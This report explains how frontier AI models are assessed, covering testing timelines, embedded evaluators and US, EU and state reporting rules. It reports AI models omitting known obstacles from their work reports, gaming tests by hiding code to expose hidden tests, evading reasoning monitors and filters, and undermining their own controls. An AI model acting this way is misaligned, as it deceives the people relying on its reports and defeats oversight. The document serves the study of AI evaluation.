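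OpenAI promises to publish its risk findings with each frontier model release, but the form varies. GPT-6.2 has its own system card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, and it already lists two October updates for GPT-6 Luna, which came out in late September. An addendum may rest on plenty of new testing, but the reader still has to work out which results are new and which OpenAI has carried over from another model.

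Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework was the only one they studied that addressed all of cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But it relied heavily on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Such wording lets the company decide when a change is large enough to act on, and makes it hard for anyone else to show that it should have acted sooner.

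Stelling and colleagues work, or worked, at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two more reviewed the results.

| Company | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Treating risk |
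|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| Median of 12 | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 54% |

The last column covers continuous monitoring as well as security against theft and safeguards against misuse, so a company's 41% or 27% there is only a rough guide to how firmly it commits to repeated testing. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The last row is more useful because it shows that a company could score 54% overall just by copying commitments its competitors have already made.

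The study has other limits. It measured whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or the company keeps it. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, so it doesn't apply to the version now in force. The most important finding for an assessor is that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear explanation. Because frameworks change between versions, as models do, a citation of either needs a version number.

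### How GPT-6.2 Astra differs from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with the model on 17 November. The main changes below come from the passages thezvi quotes and discusses.

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Reached High, the first model OpenAI has released at that level |
| Cybersecurity | Still Critical, and more capable |
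| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Reporting on its own work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse in testing, after which OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries |
| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it |
| Avoiding monitors that read its reasoning | Better in some tests |

OpenAI judged the model's capacity for self-improvement partly by testing it on research work. The model had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster code for a company chip, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and train other models to make predictions from competition data. Another test, NanoGPT, required it to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. Mowshowitz called the improvement on NanoGPT a "huge jump". He thought the tests were incomplete on their own, but good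 enough when combined with what OpenAI had learned from using the model.

The six-month limit in Anthropic's old rule would not have caught this change, because GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Whether a fourfold compute trigger would have caught it depends on figures that OpenAI hasn't published. Testing a sibling model would not have been enough either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, stayed below High, although the two models have the same ratings for cyber and biological risk.

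The fall in jailbreak resistance is more surprising, since OpenAI had made robustness one of the main safety claims for GPT-6 Astra. It had introduced new training techniques for that model and repeated earlier jailbreaks to make sure they no longer worked. The next release in the tier lost some of that resistance. To its credit, OpenAI found the problem before launch and responded, but Mowshowitz considered it only partly fixed.

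Leaving obstacles out of a report could matter more in everyday use. A user who gives a model a long task relies on its report to learn what went wrong. If the report omits a failed step that the model had detected, the user may approve unfinished work.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the point release that OpenAI cancelled, had a related fault, and the company's explanation suggests how a revision can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. The model was less lazy than earlier ones but did not stay within scope reliably enough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An assessment that checked only for laziness would have made it look like a better model.

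### The case for lighter checks

Developers have good reasons not to repeat the full assessment for each revision. Full assessments occupy a small number of outside experts, who might learn more from one careful study than from five hurried ones. A four-week assessment of GPT-6 Sol that started on its release date, 22 September, would have ended after GPT-6.1 Sol was released. Some revisions also make a model safer by fixing a known fault, and delaying them for four weeks would leave customers using the faulty version.

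GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't refute this argument, because only its number suggested a small revision. It was a new flagship with a clear gain on a general benchmark, and OpenAI gave it a full card. The case does show that point releases shouldn't be treated as minor by default, and that a light check has to be broad. A quick look at cyber and biology scores would have missed the change in self-improvement, the weaker resistance to jailbreaks and the less candid reports.

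Much of that broad testing is inexpensive because a developer can automatically rerun old jailbreaks, as well as coding and research tasks that have numerical scores. Checking whether a model reports its obstacles is harder because it requires comparing the report with what happened. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, and counted roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating such a simulation for each revision would test behaviour on realistic work, and OpenAI could bear the cost more easily than any outside evaluator.

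The hardest problem for light checks is that an unchanged score may hide a change in the model. Mowshowitz argues that evaluations become more misleading as models improve, so similar alignment scores for a more capable model mean that the developer is losing ground. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, since a stable score may also mean stable behaviour. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested and was sometimes better at avoiding monitors, which makes his reading more plausible. Signs of either in a light check should therefore lead to a fuller assessment, even if all other results are unchanged.

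Even when a revision passes, the developer should explain why the old results still apply. OpenAI's statement that its approach to safety for GPT-5.2 was "largely the same" describes only what the company did to the model. To rely on the earlier assessment, a reader also needs results from GPT-5.2 itself, alongside those from the last version that had a full assessment.

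## Planning an assessment that fits the time available

Three days of testing can reveal a serious problem in a model, but can't show that there isn't one. Even thirty days can't rule out behaviour that appears once in several thousand uses. An assessor with a fixed deadline has to choose tests that will finish in time and claim no more than the results support.

### Where the time goes

The schedule below is one way to plan 28 days of testing followed by ten days of writing and checking. The dates are illustrative, and several kinds of work overlap.

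| Work | Days | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Before day 1 | Contracts, accounts and security checks |
| Adapting the harness | 1–3 | How well the developer documents its tools and memory settings |
| Drawing out full capability | 3–10 | The computing budget and the number of set-ups to try |
| Expert attempts on safeguards | 5–21 | Experts' time, and how often the developer makes repairs |
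| Running long tasks | 8–24 | The length of a single run |
| Reading transcripts | 4–28 | The number of runs and the reliability of automated readers |
| Reporting | 29–38 | The developer's review for confidential material |

Good access shortens the steps that follow. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. The guide matters because memory settings alone can change Sol's scores greatly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Without it, a tester could spend days finding such settings or never find them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which needed much less preparation than agents with tools.

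Extra machines allow more runs at once, but they don't shorten any single run. If a task takes the model 16 hours and testers discover a fault at the end, repeating the run takes another 16. Testers should therefore try the harness on a few short tasks before they start the long ones.

Attacks on safeguards take an unpredictable amount of time. AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber protections after six hours of expert work. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A quick success is still informative, but a failed attack is informative only in proportion to the effort behind it. Since a success usually leads to repairs, the plan should reserve a few days for retesting after the developer's last expected change.

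Reporting can take longer than testing. METR examined the risks from AI agents inside four companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published the results, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, about two months later. Even reviewing a document can take weeks. METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and a revised version on 3 March. It published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the date on the first version.

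### What a larger computing budget changes

A tight token budget lowers scores more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured how much six models' scores rose, on average, with larger budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
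| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models vary widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, but the differences between benchmarks are still useful for planning. A tester short of time can stop early on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual budget, and use the time saved to test cybersecurity. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving even at the limit of 50 million tokens per run, so their scores are lower bounds.

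Testers can also split a budget into several shorter runs and count a task as solved if any run succeeds. Ten short runs in parallel finish sooner than one long run, and on Humanity's Last Exam splitting also raised the average score from 42% to 61%. But on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs beat a single run only when the total budget was close to the study's maximum. Newer models also gained less from splitting. Testers who replace long runs with many short ones to save time may therefore underestimate the newest models on the tasks most like an agent's real work.

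Feedback also affects how much a larger budget helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they did not. Feedback is realistic in a cyber test because a hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for an open question that nobody can check immediately.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets rather than just one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on the model's capability. The study used one simple harness, so a better one might have raised some scores.

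### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was deciding what counted as a success, which a larger budget would not have solved. METR measures a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

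Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
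|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | More than 270 | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the task as instructed, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to succeed without cheating. Counting it as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

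METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That is reasonable, but the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own data. An assessor planning a similar test should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, publish the alternatives, and allow enough time to read the transcripts, because without reading them METR could have mistaken an 11-hour model for a 270-hour one.

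### How many runs it takes to see rare behaviour

Suppose a model completes 122 test runs without misbehaving once. The true rate could still be well above zero. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate at which a clean record would still occur one time in twenty:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of runs), or roughly 3 ÷ number of runs

For 122 runs, the shortcut gives 2.5% and the exact formula gives 2.4%. A model that misbehaves on average once in every 41 runs could therefore pass this test by chance.

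The same reasoning gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once:

runs needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − rate), or roughly 3 ÷ rate

A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If each run takes 16 hours and the tester can keep 100 going in parallel, the testing takes 30 rounds of 16 hours, or 20 days.

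Testers also need time to find the behaviour in the transcripts. Reading 3,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working days for a team of five. Most testers will use another AI model as a judge to pick out suspicious transcripts, but Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that such judges may miss harmful information or give higher ratings to long answers or to models from their own developer. If a judge catches 80% of cases, the number of runs needed rises to about 3,750 and the testing time to 25 days.

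Long test runs are impractical for finding very rare behaviour. A 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would require about 30,000 runs, or 200 days at the same capacity. Events as rare as the filter evasions that Anthropic's monitors caught in Mythos 5.1 are much easier to find by monitoring a model in use than by testing it before release.

Testers can shorten the search by making misbehaviour more tempting, as OpenAI did with its decoy targets and Anthropic with its weakened sandbox. This can show within days that a model will misbehave under some conditions, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The formulas also assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand repetitions of one task are weak evidence about other tasks, and a model that recognises a test may behave well in all 3,000 runs.

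### What three days, two weeks and thirty days can support

The table below assumes 100 parallel runs of 16 hours each, all testing for the same behaviour. It allows one day for set-up in the shortest test and three days in the others.

| Time | Completed runs | Upper bound if none shows the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | 300 | 1.0%, or 1 in 100 |
| Two weeks | 1,600 | 0.19%, or about 1 in 530 |
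| Thirty days | 4,000 | 0.075%, or about 1 in 1,300 |

These are best cases, because no tester would spend the whole period on one behaviour.

In three days, testers can confirm which model they have, run automated benchmarks, compare the results with the previous version's, and briefly try to bypass the safeguards. A high score or a working jailbreak is a firm finding, unlike a low score or a failed attack. A fair report would say that the model can do at least this much, or that this protection fails, without calling the model safe.

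In two weeks, testers can try several harnesses and token budgets to see whether scores are still rising. They can also investigate suspicious results and, if the developer makes repairs quickly, retest one broken safeguard. This work can support a conclusion about a single field, such as that a model probably falls short of a cyber threshold. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 on biology alone, so covering cyber, biology and misalignment in two weeks would require separate teams working in parallel.

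In thirty days, testers can cover several fields, run long tasks repeatedly, mount a sustained attack on the safeguards and check the final configuration. They can then compare the model with the developer's thresholds and explain what evidence would change their conclusions. However long they have, they can't judge how the company supervises its own use of the model without access to its records and staff.

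### How many assessments run at once

The number of models under test at any time depends on how many developers there are, how long each test lasts and how often each developer releases a model:

average load = number of developers × length of test ÷ release interval

If seven developers each release a model every 45 days and each assessment takes 28 days, an average of 7 × 28 ÷ 45, or 4.4, models will be under assessment at once. If the interval between releases shrinks to 30 days, the average rises to 6.5. An interval of 45 days is between the strict and broad averages for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but most other developers release less often.

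An evaluator has to prepare for more than the average, because releases cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both released a model on 5 February. If releases arrived at random, five teams would not be enough more than a quarter of the time, and an evaluator would need eight teams to meet demand 95% of the time. Some of those eight would often be idle, which is hard for a small non-profit to afford.

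If the same people also spend ten days writing the report, each assessment occupies them for 38 days. At a 45-day interval, the average number of teams occupied rises from 4.4 to 5.9, or about 35 specialists with six people per team.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two model evaluation reports for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, although METR also tested other models, including Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 models this year, by the counts given earlier. No single organisation of this kind could fully assess every release, so evaluators have to choose which ones to assess fully or find ways to save time.

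### Ways to gain time

Early checkpoints let testing begin before the developer has finished the model. OpenAI has supported outside tests of them since GPT-4. METR needed early access to publish its GPT-5.6 Sol findings on the day OpenAI announced the model, and its Opus 5.5 summary on the day that model was released. However, the model may change after the early tests, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two tests. A good plan is to run the full set of tests on the early checkpoint and repeat a smaller set on the final model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that compared the model with pre-release checkpoints in this way. If the repeated results differ by more than chance would explain, the tester has to rerun the remaining tests on the final model.

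Automated suites take a lot of work to build but little to rerun, so they are the best use of the first day. They lose value when their questions leak into training data or when developers train models to do well on them. Keeping the questions private helps, though perhaps not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of developers, testers and customers, and presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses. In the simulation, private questions narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Suites that send only a single prompt also miss harm that develops over a conversation, and Anthropic now recommends having a second model play the user.

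Testing only what changed can save most of the work if the earlier assessment was thorough. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR started from its GPT-5 report, which had found that further small improvements were unlikely to create certain serious risks. METR checked that nothing important had changed in the model's architecture, training incentives or freedom to act, and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. This worked because METR had stated in advance what its conclusion depended on. The same approach would have been a poor fit for GPT-6.2 Astra, which changed in several areas at once.

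Staged access gives testers something close to the final product while few people can use it. The 13-day previews of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 were about long enough for a two-week assessment. The developer may still adjust the safeguards during a preview, so the last few days matter most.

Testing after release avoids the problem of the changing model. Testers can buy the product, examine exactly what customers get and publish without the developer's permission. Three of the 15 entries on METR's list, all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, involved no company. However, outsiders testing a closed model this way usually can't switch off its safeguards or read its raw reasoning, and customers are exposed while the test runs. Late results can still be valuable. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra came out on day 25 after release, and the next Astra arrived 50 days later. The developer should agree before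 launch which findings would make it restrict or withdraw the model, because otherwise a late result may change nothing.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside the developer, with access to its staff, records and unfinished models. This removes much of the wait for access and lets testing start during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

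Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, as the first step in a proposal to slow the pace of AI development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

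METR's six researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, in the lowest of three tiers, does narrower reviews and needs approval before it publishes.

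OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later, on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
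| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second test of its monitors | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not given |

These projects are not timed to releases. OpenAI releases a flagship model every 57 days on average, so Apollo's four-month project would span two releases, and Transluce's six-week project would take up most of the time between one release and the next. Their findings will therefore describe how OpenAI trains and monitors models in general. They may arrive too late to inform the decision to release a particular model, so a developer still needs someone to test the next one before launch.

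OpenAI's arrangement also falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and the investigations but agreed that OpenAI had not fulfilled the promise.

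### Independence, confidentiality and cost

Money is the most obvious threat to independence. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they sell services to the companies they test. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly for its work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company, a condition Accenture would not meet.

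METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens. The tokens are worth a lot, since 3,000 runs could use 150 billion of them at the 50 million per run that AISI allowed for hacking challenges. A developer could make such a test impossible by withdrawing them. METR's record is the best reply to doubts about it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* publicly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, and Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months later.

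Confidentiality terms can weaken a report even if its conclusions stay the same. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review had not altered its findings, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic's October terms are better on this point. Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall in between. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers would know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

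Developers have legitimate reasons for some of these limits, since evaluators may work for several competitors and can be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce these risks by keeping their teams' work separate. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Keeping sensitive files on the developer's premises also helps.

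Confidentiality rules can also discourage employees from speaking to assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff need to know exactly what they may tell an assessor, because interviews are of little use if employees are afraid to answer.

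Six people can test a few specific claims well, provided that they choose the claims and list what they did not examine. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," adding that a team of that size would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He is right if an audit means examining everything.

Embedding assessors at developers also looks less extravagant when its staffing is compared with that of separate assessments. Six people at each of seven developers would be 42 people, however often the companies released models. Assessing every release separately and writing up the results would need about 35 people if releases were 45 days apart, and 53 if they were 30 days apart. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so money is available for at least part of this.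 Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that resources and access may still achieve little if the findings have no influence on the company's decisions.

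## Applying government review periods and reporting deadlines

As of early December 2026, no American or European law requires official approval before a developer releases a frontier model. Most deadlines are for documents, and several allow more time than OpenAI now takes to replace its flagship model. An assessor can learn from the rules which records should exist, but not whether anyone outside the company examined the model.

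### The rules side by side

| Regime | Trigger | What is due, and when | Internal use | Revisions | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Executive Order 14409 | The model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold | Voluntary government access, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Not covered on its own | Not mentioned | None under the order |
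| California, SB 53 | A large developer offers a frontier model to third parties or uses it extensively in-house | Public report by deployment; confidential summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | Covered, but "extensive" has no definition | The developer decides which changes are substantial | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Nearly the same as California's | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration every two years | As in California | As in California | None for a single model |
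| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Training uses more than 10^25 operations, or the Commission designates the model | Notice within two weeks; a detailed report when the model reaches the market | Disputed | Updated report after a material change | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| United Kingdom | The developer agrees to a test | Nothing by law | By agreement | By agreement | None |
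| China | A public service could influence public opinion | Security assessment and filing | Not covered | The company updates its filing | Yes, in practice |

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, too late to affect any model discussed here. In Britain, AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that keeps a model in-house doesn't have to file it.

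The next table compares the main deadlines with OpenAI's average of 57 days between flagship releases in 2026. Anthropic's strict average of 55 days would give almost the same results.

| Deadline | Days | Average flagship intervals |
|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | 3 | 0.05 |
| EU notification | 14 | 0.25 |
| California incident report | 15 | 0.26 |
| Federal access before release to partners | Up to 30 | 0.5 |
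| Quarterly summary of internal risks | About 91 | 1.6 |
| Yearly review of a developer's safety framework | 365 | 6.4 |

Deadlines for reporting incidents are short enough for regulators to learn of a failure while the model is still current, but periodic reports take much longer.

### The 30 days in the federal order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

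A developer can ask whether a model still in development meets that description. If it does, the developer can give the government access and help choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could automate AI research, would not qualify on those grounds.

In the order, the 30 days of government access come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Summaries often misplace this period. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes access for 30 days before deployment, which a reader could take to mean before public release. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview like GPT-5.6's, the government would first see the model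 43 days before the public did. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a single day of access would fit the wording.

One draft of the order allowed 90 days, longer than any interval between OpenAI's flagship releases this year. Morrison Foerster reports that Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the country less competitive in AI. Pompilio (2026) reports in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

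The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This gives developers only limited protection, because it restricts what officials can do under that section, while another part of the order preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5.

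Lawyers treated the voluntary review period as something companies should plan for. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the institutions it builds, including the NSA benchmark and a government-managed review window. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. This advice was sensible, since later that month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

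### The unpublished framework and what followed

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

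The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition from left and right wanted the White House to release it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favoured large companies, because officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The argument is strong even though the scheme is voluntary, because a small company can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and customers may come to expect models that have passed it.

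The group Protect Democracy sued under freedom-of-information law and obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". An assessor therefore can't check a company's claim that it followed the federal framework against a full public text. The company should support its claim with the dates of access, the version supplied and any finding it is free to share.

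CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, which carries an Associated Press report, says the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could let politics shape its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

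The centre did help write new guidance with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines the controls on it. The practices include confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The guidance applies to the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened, but companies don't have to follow it.

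The latest federal deadlines come from a separate accord between the White House and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines apply to companies rather than individual models, so a developer could meet all of them without an outsider testing its next release.

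### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions. Both impose their heaviest duties on large frontier developers. California defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Both acts define deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a limited release to business partners can make the report due weeks before general availability. California exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

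*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper's study of the law as of January 2026, explains that New York's act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California's gives them 15 days. Both acts require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also makes large developers register, which California does not, so its regulator at least knows whom it is supervising. Only California protects whistleblowers, specifically employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

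Neither state approves models. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only after a developer has failed to meet a requirement. A company may satisfy SB 53's disclosure rule by accurately reporting weak testing, so compliance with the law doesn't establish that the testing was adequate.

In a year of trying to override state AI laws, the Trump administration has produced an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Developers should plan on the state deadlines applying unless a court or Congress changes them.

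### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before staff have a usable model. The Commission then learns from the notice that a model is coming, but little about how it will behave.

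The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has declined. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. The report includes their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In some cases they can supply an interim version at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later.

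The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of how long evaluators need for most risks and methods, which matches the 28-day assessment assumed earlier. This figure is not a legal minimum, so an assessor should check the current wording before holding a developer to it.

After a revision, the developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety justification no longer holds. According to Kwon and Casper, changes that can require an update include access to new tools and more computing power at the time of use. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

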